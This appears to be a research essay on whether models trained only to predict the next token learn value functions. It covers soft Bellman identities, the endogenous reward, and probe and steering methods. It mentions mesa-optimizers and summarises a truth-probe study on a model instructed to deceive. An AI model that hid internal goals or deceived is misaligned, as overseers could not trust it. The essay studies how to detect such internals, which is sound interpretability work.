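# Why next-token predictors learn value functions without reinforcement learning

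## Next-token prediction, value functions and how to look for one

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For most of its training, developers repeatedly give the network the beginning of an existing text and adjust it to raise the probability of the token that came next. The same method works on anything that can be written as a sequence, and researchers have applied it to chess moves and robot motor commands.

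A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given point, for instance the chance of winning from a particular chess position. Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a network on rewards earned by its own actions, often builds such estimates on purpose. Next-token prediction does not, but researchers have found quantities that look like value estimates inside networks trained only to predict or imitate. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, found one in robot controllers that had learned only by copying demonstrations. These findings raise the questions of why prediction would produce such quantities and whether they matter. They might matter because a value estimate could be an early part of a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches among options for those that score well on an objective it represents internally.

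### The training objective

Write x for the opening context and a₁, a₂, …, a_H for the tokens that follow it in some training text. The network, with adjustable parameters θ, supplies a probability π_θ for each token given everything before it. The next-token loss for that text is

L(θ) = − Σₕ log π_θ(aₕ | x, a₁, …, aₕ₋₁)

and training lowers the total over all the texts. A token to which the network gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. One at probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, lowering this loss is the same as raising the probability of the training texts as wholes.

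Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, recast this as a decision problem. The state is the context plus all tokens so far, the action is the next token, and acting appends that token to the state. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, so the network is a policy. The training texts are treated as recordings of a demonstrator's actions, and next-token prediction becomes imitation learning, which means training a network to reproduce those actions. Researchers call this basic form of imitation learning "behavior cloning", and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) states the same equivalence for the pretraining of language models. The decision problem has states, actions and transitions but no reward. Rohatgi and colleagues use reward only afterwards, to judge what the network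 produces.

In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrite the next-token loss in the form of an RL objective by treating each token as a complete one-step episode. If the network samples the token that appears in the text, it earns a reward equal to one divided by the probability it had given that token. Any other token earns zero. The resulting gradient is exactly the gradient of the next-token loss. But this reward depends only on the current state and token, not on whether a proof turns out to be correct or a game is won, so the rewriting does not introduce a value function.

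### Value in a three-move game

Suppose a player writes three letters, each U or D, and wins if at least two are U. A win earns a reward of 1 at the end, and there are no other rewards. Each letter is U with probability 1/2, regardless of the earlier letters.

The return is the total reward still to come. (In longer problems, a discount factor γ slightly below 1 usually shrinks later rewards; here γ is 1.) The remaining definitions are standard and follow the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the player follows a given policy. Four of the eight equally likely records are wins, so V at the start is 0.5. After an opening U, three of the four remaining records are wins, so V is 0.75.

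The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. At the start, Q is 0.75 for U and 0.25 for D. The advantage, Q(s,a) minus V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. It is +0.25 for U and −0.25 for D. The advantage always averages to zero over the policy's choices.

Values belong to a policy as much as to a position, as the same game shows with other players.

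| Letters so far | U half the time | U 80% of the time | Always U from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| U | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |
| one U, one D | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The temporal-difference (TD) error is the change in estimated value from one step to the next, including any reward received: δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the new state. In the record UDU from the even-handed player, the first U raises the value from 0.5 to 0.75, so the error is +0.25. The D lowers the value back to 0.5, an error of −0.25. The last U wins the game and earns a reward of 1, compared with an estimate of 0.5, so the error is +0.5.

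RL methods that learn values use errors like these as a training signal. Suppose an untrained estimator starts at 0.5 everywhere and moves a tenth of the way towards each new piece of evidence. In Monte Carlo learning it waits for the end of the game, sees the win, and raises its estimate for the position "U" from 0.5 to 0.55. In TD learning it compares "U" with the next position, "UD". Both stand at 0.5, so "U" stays put this time; only "UD", one step from the reward, moves up. News of the win reaches "U" in later games. With either method some number in the system has the job of being the value, and a formula corrects it when it is wrong. (Not all of RL works this way. Some methods adjust the policy directly from returns and use a value estimate, if at all, as a baseline that cuts down noise.)

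A next-token predictor trained on thousands of records from the same player can reach a loss no lower than 0.69 per letter. It reaches that minimum by giving U a probability of 0.5 at every point, which it can do while ignoring its input. The records do not include who won, and the loss has no term for winning.

### Computable, decodable, used

The statement that such a network "has a value function" can mean several things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for another.

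It may mean that a value function is *computable* from the network's output probabilities. This is true of the predictor just described, since anyone who knows the rules can multiply the probabilities along each of the eight records and add the products for the winning ones. But the researcher does this calculation outside the network and supplies the reward. A variant called soft value, which replaces the maximum over continuations with a smooth version, needs no outside reward.

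It may mean that a value is *decodable* from the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. A computable value is not necessarily decodable, because the ideal predictor of the even-handed player does not need to keep count of anything.

Or it may mean that the network uses the value, so that altering the internal estimate changes which output the network chooses. A layer can hold information that no later layer uses. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes a similar distinction for representations of the future in language models. It separates future-directed content, the computation that builds it, and its causal guidance of a choice, and requires separate evidence for each.

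### Whose value

"How well things will turn out" is also ambiguous about whose outcome is meant and who is choosing the actions. A predictor might estimate the demonstrator's prospects, which would help it predict the demonstrator's next action. It might estimate the prospects of a character described in the text. In a story about a losing general, the character's value is low even when the model predicts the text well, and in a chess record there are two players whose values move in opposite directions. Or the model might estimate the chance that the answer it is about to generate will be correct.

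These can differ even in the three-letter game. Suppose we train a predictor on records that don't name the player, half from the even-handed player and half from the one who writes U 80 percent of the time. For a record that opens with D, the value is 0.25 if the even-handed player wrote it and 0.64 if the stronger player did. The even-handed player writes D more often, so the odds are five to two that this player wrote the record. A perfect predictor that finishes the record itself would therefore win about 36 percent of the time, which is neither player's value.

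With a single demonstrator, the gap can close. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, for any score between 0 and 1, a network's average score falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole sequences (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). If the network can represent the demonstrator exactly, that distance shrinks with more data, however long the sequences are. If it can't, next-token training can settle on a network whose squared distance grows with sequence length, even though a much closer one was available. So on long outputs, an accurate estimate of the demonstrator's success could be a poor estimate of the network's own.

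### Probes and their controls

Researchers usually test decodability with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a frozen network's activations. They collect activations h from many positions, label each with the true value, and fit a formula such as v̂ = w·h + b. If the formula predicts the value well on positions not used to fit it, the value is decodable. When the formula is linear, as it is here, the vector w also defines a direction in activation space.

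A linear probe can predict value accurately from a network that has not learned to compute it. In the letter game after two moves, the even-handed player's value is exactly half the number of U's so far, so a probe could recover it perfectly from a network that only copied its input. As a control, researchers therefore fit the same probe to an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several studies in which random features alone supported substantial decoding, so only the margin above this baseline is evidence of learning. The baseline was high in the robot study, where probes on random projections, which involve no learning, explained 39 percent of the variance in eventual success on tasks held out from the probe's training. Probes on the best learned features explained about 55 percent.

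A second worry is that the probe learns to compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Belinkov describes Hewitt and Liang's remedy, which is to train a fresh probe on randomly assigned labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity, while more flexible probes tend to have low selectivity because they can memorize the random labels. Some checks called "shuffled labels" are weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their probe could tell which of two moments in the same task, at the same time step, was closer to success. It was right 94 percent of the time, against 50 percent under shuffling. But they shuffled by randomly swapping which moment counted as closer when scoring the pairs, so any probe would score 50 percent. Matching the task and time step is the informative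 control, because it rules out a probe that relies only on the time step or the identity of the task.

A negative result is also hard to interpret. Sion looked in a language model for traces of the paths it had not chosen in small symbolic mazes. In one version of the task, identifying the chosen path was enough to work out the answer by elimination, so success would have proved little. In a version that fixed this flaw, the decoder scored 52 percent, against 50 percent for guessing. Sion treats this as a limit on what the decoder could detect in that setting and does not conclude that the model represented nothing.

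### Steering and ablation

Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov cites work showing that probes can recover a property from a network even when that property was not useful for the task the network was trained on. Researchers have to intervene on the network to test whether it uses the information.

Steering means changing a network's activations along a chosen direction to see how its output changes. If w is the probe's direction for value, the researcher adds a multiple of w to the activation h while the network runs. A network that uses the estimate should then behave as if its prospects were better. Ablation removes the information instead. For a single direction, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which leaves the activation with no component along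 w. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced deleting a property this way and measuring how much worse the network performs its main task.

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) describe a signal that can be decoded from a model's activations but shows no sign of being used. They gave the language model Gemma gambling and investment scenarios in which an earlier gain or loss was either settled or still open, a difference that affects how much risk people take. A direction in the activations separated the two cases, including in held-out prompts. Steering along this direction did not reliably change the model's bets. The median change was zero at every strength, and steering in either direction slightly raised the average bet. They tested only one direction at one layer, so another representation of the same fact might still affect the bets.

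A probe can also pick up features the model uses alongside features it uses much less. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe in a Gemma model instructed to deceive, and split the model's activations into thousands of features. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Ablating these shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for an equal number of features aligned only with the probe and 1 percent for random features. Part of this gap arises because the shared features were selected for their influence on the answer. On held-out statements, ablating the shared features flipped 12 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for the probe-only features.

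Successful steering gives only limited evidence of how a network produces a behavior. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one direction reliably switched the language in which several models wrote, but removing it did not eliminate their control over which language to use. The direction was therefore sufficient to change the behavior but only part of what produced it. When ablation changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues add that steering can disturb several features at once and produce the expected behavior by an unintended route. They accept steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

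Other people may be able to use a value signal that the network itself does not use. Zhang and colleagues had a program choose among a robot controller's candidate actions partly by probe score, and the robot succeeded more often on some tasks. This shows that the signal is informative. It does not establish that the controller uses the signal when it runs without that program, because the program selected the actions and had a simulator to try each one out.

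### Base models and post-trained models

The language models that people talk to are first trained to predict the next token on a large body of text, then trained further. A model that has had only this first stage, called pretraining, is a base model. Post-training is the training that follows, such as fine-tuning on chosen answers, preference training and RL. Post-training can involve imitation as well as reward. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that supervised fine-tuning mostly keeps the next-token loss. But if developers keep only correct answers for fine-tuning, the data carries information about success even though the loss is the same. The data used before RL can also include more than ordinary human text. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained their models on an intermediate set of 100 billion tokens, heavy in reasoning and about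 5 percent synthetic, before starting RL.

This affects how much we can learn about prediction from an experiment. Many studies of language models' internals use post-trained models. The Gemma model in the truth-probe experiment, for example, had been tuned to follow instructions. Finding a value estimate in such a model doesn't alone show whether it came from prediction or from later training. A base model provides better evidence, and a network that researchers have trained from scratch themselves, on records whose contents they know, is better still.

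## The value function implied by any set of next-token probabilities

To compute the value of a position in the letter game, we needed the predictor's probabilities and the rule for winning. We don't need the rule if we also use the probabilities to define the reward, so that likelier sequences score higher. Every next-token predictor, good or bad, then has a value function that we can compute from its probabilities alone. Some researchers have taken this to mean that language models learn rewards during pretraining, and those who report "value neurons" in language models use it as motivation.

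### From sequence scores to the next token

Suppose each sequence y that could follow a context x has a score R(x, y), and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

p(y | x) = exp(R(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of exp(R) over all possible sequences, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call a model in this form an energy-based model, where the energy is −R. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) uses this form to describe much of machine learning. It includes language models because the negative logarithms of their next-token probabilities add up to an energy. Any distribution that gives every sequence some probability can be written in this form by setting R to the log-probability, which makes Z equal to 1.

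Take four two-letter sequences with these scores:

| Sequence | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 2 | 7.389 | 0.534 |
| AY | 0 | 1.000 | 0.072 |
| BX | 1 | 2.718 | 0.197 |
| BY | 1 | 2.718 | 0.197 |

A next-token predictor outputs the first letter before the second exists. The correct probability of A is the combined probability of the two sequences that begin with A, (7.389 + 1) / 13.826 = 0.607. So the correct probability of the first letter depends on the score of every possible ending.

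The soft value V of a partial sequence is the logarithm of a sum, over all its continuations, of each continuation's exponentiated score. A's two continuations have scores of 2 and 0, so V(A) = log(7.389 + 1) = 2.127. B's two continuations each have a score of 1, so V(B) = log(2.718 + 2.718) = 1.693. The normalizing constant Z cancels when we divide P(A) by P(B), so the log-odds of A over B are V(A) − V(B) = 0.434.

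Soft value differs from the expected return of the previous section. The plain average of the scores is 1 after either letter, but the exact predictor gives A the higher probability because exponentiating gives the high score of AX extra weight. Soft value also rises with the number of continuations. V(B) exceeds the best score available after B by log 2, because two sequences share that score. If B had four endings that scored 1, V(B) would be 2.386 and P(A) would fall to 0.436, even though AX would still have the highest score. Soft value equals the expected score under the predictor's probabilities plus the entropy of the continuation, a measure of how unpredictable it is. For B that is 1 + 0.693, and for A it is 1.762 + 0.365.

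### The soft Bellman equation

For longer sequences, we split the score into a reward r(s, a) for each token a added to context s. (If a score doesn't split naturally, the last token can carry all of it.) Then we work backwards. The probability of the last token is proportional to exp(r). Summing over all possible last tokens gives the probability of the sequence without its ending, and leaves behind a factor exp(V) that multiplies the exponentiated reward of the token before. Repeating this step back to the start gives

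q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(q(s, a) − V(s))

where s′ is the context with a appended, and V is zero once the sequence has ended. The first two lines make up the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation for the best possible policy has the same first line but sets V(s) to the largest q(s, a) instead of the log-sum.

The soft version comes from maximum-entropy RL, in which an agent receives its reward plus a bonus for unpredictable choices. A temperature α sets the size of the bonus, and the value of a state is V(s) = α log Σ exp(q/α). At α = 0.1 the soft values of A and B are 2.000 and 1.069, close to the best scores after each letter. The optimal policy takes better actions more often but does not always take the best one.

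*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) derives this equation from the chain rule of probability alone. An autoregressive model produces a sequence one token at a time. In the paper, q is the network's logits, the raw scores that its final layer gives to the possible next tokens before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. To convert rewards to logits, one adds the soft value of the next context, starting at the end of the sequence and working back. Subtracting that value converts logits back to rewards: r(s, a) = q(s, a) − V(s′). Each set of rewards matches exactly one set of logits, and both give every sequence the same probability.

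Computing rewards from logits along a sequence takes work proportional to the vocabulary size times the length, while computing logits from rewards takes work that grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations. Training doesn't require summing over them, because a model that fits the sequences perfectly already has logits that include the soft values. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) had earlier described an autoregressive model as something one could obtain by distilling an energy-based model.

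Blondel and colleagues prove two main results about how closely a next-token model can match this look-ahead. Next-token training and training an energy-based model on whole sequences have the same minimum loss if both models can represent any function. When the logits are imperfect, the KL divergence between the two models' distributions, which measures how much they differ, is at most 2H times the largest logit error, where H is the maximum sequence length. With 100 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, this allows a divergence of up to 2, so small errors can matter over long sequences. For any desired accuracy, there is a transformer that reaches it, but the theorem they rely on requires an embedding dimension that grows with the vocabulary.

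Blondel and colleagues use these results against Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that next-token training is inherently short-sighted. If the lowest possible loss already requires outputs that take the future into account, failures to plan must come from the difficulty of reaching that loss. This seems right as a point about the objective. But the difficulty may be severe, as Blondel and colleagues acknowledge, since a network that sees only earlier tokens has to produce a number that summarizes all possible later ones. Their proof that the two kinds of model have the same minimum loss doesn't account for optimization or approximation errors. The two kinds did converge to the same loss in their experiments, but the larger network had only 76,609 parameters, and there were at most 65,536 possible sequences, few enough to sum over exactly.

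The plain-language summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* describes a perfect predictor as "acting as if it had planned out its entire response in advance". The words "as if" are accurate because the proof covers only the predictor's outputs, not how a network computes them.

### The endogenous reward

Inverse RL infers a reward function from a demonstrator's behavior. Many rewards can explain the same behavior, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. To choose among them, maximum-entropy inverse RL looks for the reward under which the demonstrator does best relative to the policy that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus.

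Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, showed that this problem turns into next-token prediction. The strongest competitor for a given reward follows the soft Bellman equation, so its policy is a softmax of soft action values Q. Li and colleagues rewrite the reward in terms of Q, and the soft values at successive steps mostly cancel. What remains is the sum over demonstrated tokens of

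Q(s, a) − α log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/α)

which is α times the log-probability of the demonstrated token. A language model's training maximizes the same quantity, so its logits are a solution to the inverse RL problem. Subtracting the next soft value from each logit gives what they call the endogenous reward:

r̂(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar link for supervised fine-tuning.

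The first theorem of Li and colleagues, which concerns comparisons between pairs of responses, assumes that the demonstrator's policy is optimal, with the entropy bonus, for some unknown true reward. Let ε be the largest gap between the model's log-probability for a token and the demonstrator's, over every context and token, and let H be the response length in tokens. Then the preferences implied by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2 in total variation, a distance that runs from 0 to 1. For responses of 500 tokens and α = 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004. A real language model is unlikely to meet this condition, because training lowers an average error over common text, while ε is the worst error anywhere. The result also depends heavily on the assumption about the demonstrator. Under that assumption, the true reward measures quality only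 if the probability that people write a text rises exponentially with its quality.

A second theorem compares the original model with one trained by RL on the endogenous reward. The original falls short of the demonstrator by at most on the order of H²ε, and the new model by at most on the order of Hε. Both are upper limits, so the theorem does not establish that the new model is better. The quadratic limit can also be too high when the network can represent the demonstrator exactly, as in Rohatgi and colleagues' result. The RL step in the theorem also has no entropy bonus, so it favors a policy that always writes the single most likely response. In the example, that policy would write AX every time. With the bonus restored, the best policy would be the original predictor.

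### The free constant in softmax

Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same, but the soft value V rises by c. Because the next-token loss depends only on the probabilities, V can shift by a different amount in each context without changing the loss.

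Three networks could therefore predict the sequences in the example equally well and have these logits:

| | Original scores | Log-probabilities | Shifted logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for A, B | 2.127, 1.693 | −0.500, −0.933 | 2.127, 1.693 |
| Logits for X, Y after A | 2, 0 | −0.127, −2.127 | −3, −5 |
| Logits for X, Y after B | 1, 1 | −0.693, −0.693 | 4, 4 |
| V(A) | 2.127 | 0 | −2.873 |
| V(B) | 1.693 | 0 | 4.693 |
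| Recovered reward for A | 0 | −0.500 | 5 |
| P(A) | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.607 |

With normalized log-probabilities as logits, V is zero in every context and the reward for each token is its log-probability. With the shifted logits, V is far higher for B than for A, although the network still writes A more often. The log-odds equal V(A) − V(B) only when writing A or B gives the same immediate reward, as in the first column, where all the reward comes at the end.

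Li and colleagues call the logits "a solution", whereas *LC-ERD* (2026) concludes that they "are inherently the soft Q-functions" that satisfy the inverse RL conditions. This doesn't follow if it means that the problem has only one solution, because all three columns of the table solve it. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) deliberately used this freedom for a different purpose, training the level of the logits to represent an energy. Blondel and colleagues had to subtract the average from each set of logits before comparing their trained networks with the theory. Even after this correction, when nearly all the probability lay on one sequence, the networks' distributions converged to the right answer but their logits did not.

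The level of V in a real network may still carry information. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) reports a test on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, using the raw logits of a frozen language model. The negative of the soft value, averaged over the tokens that stated the model's moves, correlated at 0.537 with how much rewards varied within a group of attempts. When it was averaged over reasoning tokens or the whole response, the correlation was indistinguishable from noise. The level tracked the spread of rewards here, not their size. So something about training can give the level a meaning, although the next-token loss does not require it to have one.

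### Reward shaping

The free constant is a case of a more general ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how to add hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. Their method gives every state a potential Φ, which can be any function, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot gets a bonus for each step towards a door. It could collect the bonus forever by walking back and forth, unless each step away loses as much as a step forward gains. Defining the bonus as the change in potential between states ensures this. Along any path the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only those of the start and the end. The start is the same for every policy, and the potential at the end is conventionally zero, so the bonus doesn't change the ranking of policies. *Policy invariance under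 reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change to the reward except rescaling may alter the best policy.

The endogenous reward is log-probability shaped with a potential of −V, as Li and colleagues point out. The two rewards have the same optimal policy, but shaping shifts the value function by the potential, which is why V differs across the columns of the table. Li and colleagues incorrectly say that the value function is also the same. In a related result about learning, Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* found that an RL agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with its Q-values shifted by the potential. For many kinds of policy, the two agents behave identically.

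With an entropy bonus, we can choose a value function for a policy first and always find a reward to match. A lemma in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this for any policy that gives every action some probability. For any function ν of the state and time that is zero at the end, there is exactly one reward for which the policy is optimal and ν is its soft value function. For text with no discounting, that reward is log π(a | s) + ν(s) − ν(s′), where s′ is the state that follows action a. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, where behavior again identifies rewards only up to shaping and changes in situations that never arise.

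Other evidence could narrow the choice. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that one can recover the reward up to a constant by observing an agent pursue it under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. Next-token data provides neither, and its only environment is one that adds each new token to the end of the context.

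### Likelihood as a measure of quality

Shaping does not affect comparisons between complete answers to the same prompt. When we add up the endogenous reward over a whole answer y to prompt x, the intermediate soft values cancel:

Σ r̂ = α log π(y | x) + V(x)

Both answers share V(x), so the one with the higher reward is the one to which the model assigns the higher probability. Li and colleagues accept this, and note that responses that occur often in the training data will have higher rewards. But a misconception can occur there more often than its correction. Length also affects the reward, because each extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number no greater than 1.

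The recovered reward tracks success only to the extent that the demonstrators succeed. In the letter game, the even-handed player writes all eight records equally often, so a perfect predictor gives wins and losses the same total reward of −2.08. For the player who writes U 80 percent of the time, UUU scores −0.67 and DDD scores −4.83, so the winning record gets the higher reward. For a player who writes D 80 percent of the time, the two scores swap, and the losing record gets the higher reward.

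Real text contains a lot of competent writing, so likelihood could still be a useful score. Li and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, where a scorer has to pick the better of two responses. Their method, the endogenous reward, averaged 70.2 percent, compared with 70.1 for the best of four reward models trained for this purpose. The best of three methods that prompted the same language model to judge the responses averaged 64.6. Most of the endogenous reward's advantage over the trained models came from chat, where it scored 84.7 and none of them exceeded 71.2. Three of the four trained models scored higher than it did on mathematics and on code. On the hardest comparisons, the endogenous reward was 49.4 percent accurate, about the same as guessing.

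The scores also depended on instructions. The method picked the preferred academic answer 76.9 percent of the time when the prompt asked for an academic style, but only 30.4 percent of the time with an entertainment prompt. This partly answers the objection that scoring by likelihood favors common answers, since a suitable prompt can make the desired kind of answer the likely one.

But these experiments do not isolate what next-token pretraining provides, because the scorer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had gone through post-training. The score also was not plain likelihood. On RM-Bench, Li and colleagues weighted each token's reward by 0.93 times the previous token's weight, down to a minimum of 0.03. In a 500-token response, the first 49 tokens would carry about half the total weight. With unequal weights, the soft values no longer cancel, so the arbitrary level of the logits affects the score,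 and their first theorem does not cover this version.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL on the endogenous reward raised its average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. In the paper's example, the original model drifted into nonsense partway through a solution and the trained one did not. Favoring more probable text could prevent such drift even if the reward doesn't estimate whether the mathematics is correct.

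*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* suggests that a model's activations can be a better guide to a response's quality than its probabilities. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models from each of six language models, using the same human preferences. One computed its reward by comparing the response's probability with its probability under the original model. The other applied a linear formula to the network's activations. The probability-based version relied more on the particular words used, and usually did worse when the responses were paraphrased or translated. Raising the probability of one answer need not raise the probability of another that means the same thing, and may even lower it. However, the probability-based version did as well or better when the tests moved to mathematics and code. Both versions learned from explicit preferences, so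 neither shows what pretraining alone would produce.

### Predictors that satisfy the identity without representing value

The identity holds for every predictor because its derivation uses only output probabilities. A printed table of those probabilities has a soft value function and an endogenous reward, and so does an untrained network with random weights. Training only changes the implied scores so that they match the data. We therefore can't use the identity to infer what any particular network represents.

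A network may predict a probability exactly without modeling the future, even when that probability depends on the future. In the example, the correct probability of A is 0.607. It combines the scores of AX and AY, and its log-odds equal a difference in soft values. But a predictor could learn it by counting first letters in records that end before the second letter.

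## What predicting a goal-directed agent requires

Counting first letters works because the same short records recur. In chess, most positions after the opening are new, so counts help little, and a predictor has to predict the next move from its causes. If the player wanted to win, one cause was how good each move looked to the player, and a predictor that can estimate this should predict better. Unlike the identity in the previous section, this argument depends on who produced the data.

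### A noisy-rational demonstrator

Suppose that a demonstrator in state s chooses action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

where Q(s, a) is the chance of winning after the move, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator prefers better moves. Researchers call such a demonstrator noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational. The formula is the softmax policy of maximum-entropy RL with β = 1/α, but Q now refers to something outside the records, the chance of winning an actual game.

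Take three moves with win chances of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.30. If nothing else distinguishes them, a predictor that knows only the legal moves can do no better than give each a probability of one third, for an average loss of 1.099. One that also knows Q and β can do better:

| β | Probabilities of the three moves | Average loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.371, 0.353, 0.275 | 1.091 | 0.008 |
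| 10 | 0.604, 0.366, 0.030 | 0.778 | 0.321 |
| 100 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 0.040 | 1.058 |

At β = 100, knowing only which move is best gives nearly all of the saving. At β = 10, it gives less than half, so the differences in value between moves matter too.

Adding 0.2 to every win chance leaves the move probabilities unchanged. At β = 10 it multiplies each exponential by e², or 7.39, which cancels just as the free constant in softmax does. The log-odds of the first move over the second remain 10 × (0.60 − 0.55) = 0.5. Predicting moves therefore requires the differences between actions, which the advantages supply (+0.027, −0.023 and −0.273 at β = 10), but not the state value V, which is 0.573 here. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one can compute a Boltzmann-rational policy from the optimal advantages alone. *Invariance in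 Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that potential shaping leaves such a policy unchanged, so more data does not help determine the level of the values.

A network might still estimate the value of the position after each move and compare the results. Or it might detect that one move loses a bishop, which gives a difference in value without an estimate of who is winning.

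Human players fit this model only roughly. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) modeled the probability of a move from how much worse a computer rated it than the best move. Probability fell as this gap grew, but simple normalization, the step that softmax uses, fitted less well than a formula with an extra logarithm. The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Week 5B (Thu 2/29)* also report that the usual log-linear choice model fails in chess.

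### Where the level of V lowers the loss

Predicting whether a player will accept a draw or resign requires knowing how well the player is doing overall. Suppose the opponent in the example offers a draw, which is worth half a win. Accepting is then a fourth action with a Q of 0.5 in every position. At β = 10, the demonstrator accepts 18 percent of the time. It would accept 3 percent of the time if every win chance were 0.2 higher and 62 percent if every win chance were 0.2 lower, although the odds among the three moves would stay the same. Resignation is similar, but its fixed value is near zero.

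Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a transformer called Allie on 91 million fast online games and treated resignation as one more move. Allie resigned in 86.4 percent of the positions where the human did, and in 0.1 percent of those where the human played on. But the test counted a resignation only if a separate output, trained on game results, also rated the position as nearly lost. The result therefore does not show that predicting moves and resignations is enough to produce a value estimate.

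Risk-taking when behind is harder to interpret. Regan and Haworth found that players made larger errors, measured in pawns, as either side's advantage grew, and larger errors when behind than when equally far ahead. They had expected that a losing player might take risks that a computer can refute but a human opponent might not. Measuring errors in pawns could also explain the pattern. According to *Sliding-Scale Problems* (2018), players rated about 2000 Elo, a strong club level, have an expected score of roughly 70 percent when one pawn ahead. On a plain logistic curve through that point, slipping from one pawn ahead to equality lowers the expected score by 20 percentage points, while slipping from five pawns ahead to four lowers it by less than 2. At β = 10, the odds in favor of the better move are 7.4 to 1 in the first case and 1.2 to 1 in the second. A predictor that measures advantage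 in pawns therefore has to account for the current advantage as well as the size of the error, while one that measures it in win chances may not. On the same curve, slipping from one pawn behind to two behind lowers the expected score by only 14 points, so larger errors when behind need not be deliberate gambles. *Sliding-Scale Problems* calls this correction competitive with its existing one but "still not compelling", so the curve may not explain the whole pattern.

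Thinking time could also depend on the level, since a player in a hopeless position has little reason to think for long. Allie's predicted times correlated with human times at 0.697, but times also depend on how hard the choice is and how much time remains, and the correlation does not separate these three factors. The level more clearly affects ordinary text, where a commentator might call a position desperate or a novelist might describe a player's relief, depending on who is winning.

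### Result tokens as value targets

If a record states the result, predicting the result token means predicting a value directly. Suppose a commentator interrupts the letter game after an opening U to reveal whether the player went on to win. The next word is "win" in three quarters of such records, so the next-token loss is lowest when the network gives that word a probability of 0.75, which is V after U. Training on these records is Monte Carlo learning with a different loss function and with the reward now in the text.

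The position of the token changes what the network has to know. If the result comes after the last letter, the network only has to count the U's. If it comes at the top, as it usually does in chess files, it affects every later letter. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, win) = π(a | s) Q(s, a) / V(s)

For the even-handed player, this gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 0.75 that a winning record starts with U. Knowing this lowers the average loss on that first letter from 0.693 to 0.562. So the ratio of Q to V can affect predictions even when the player chooses at random.

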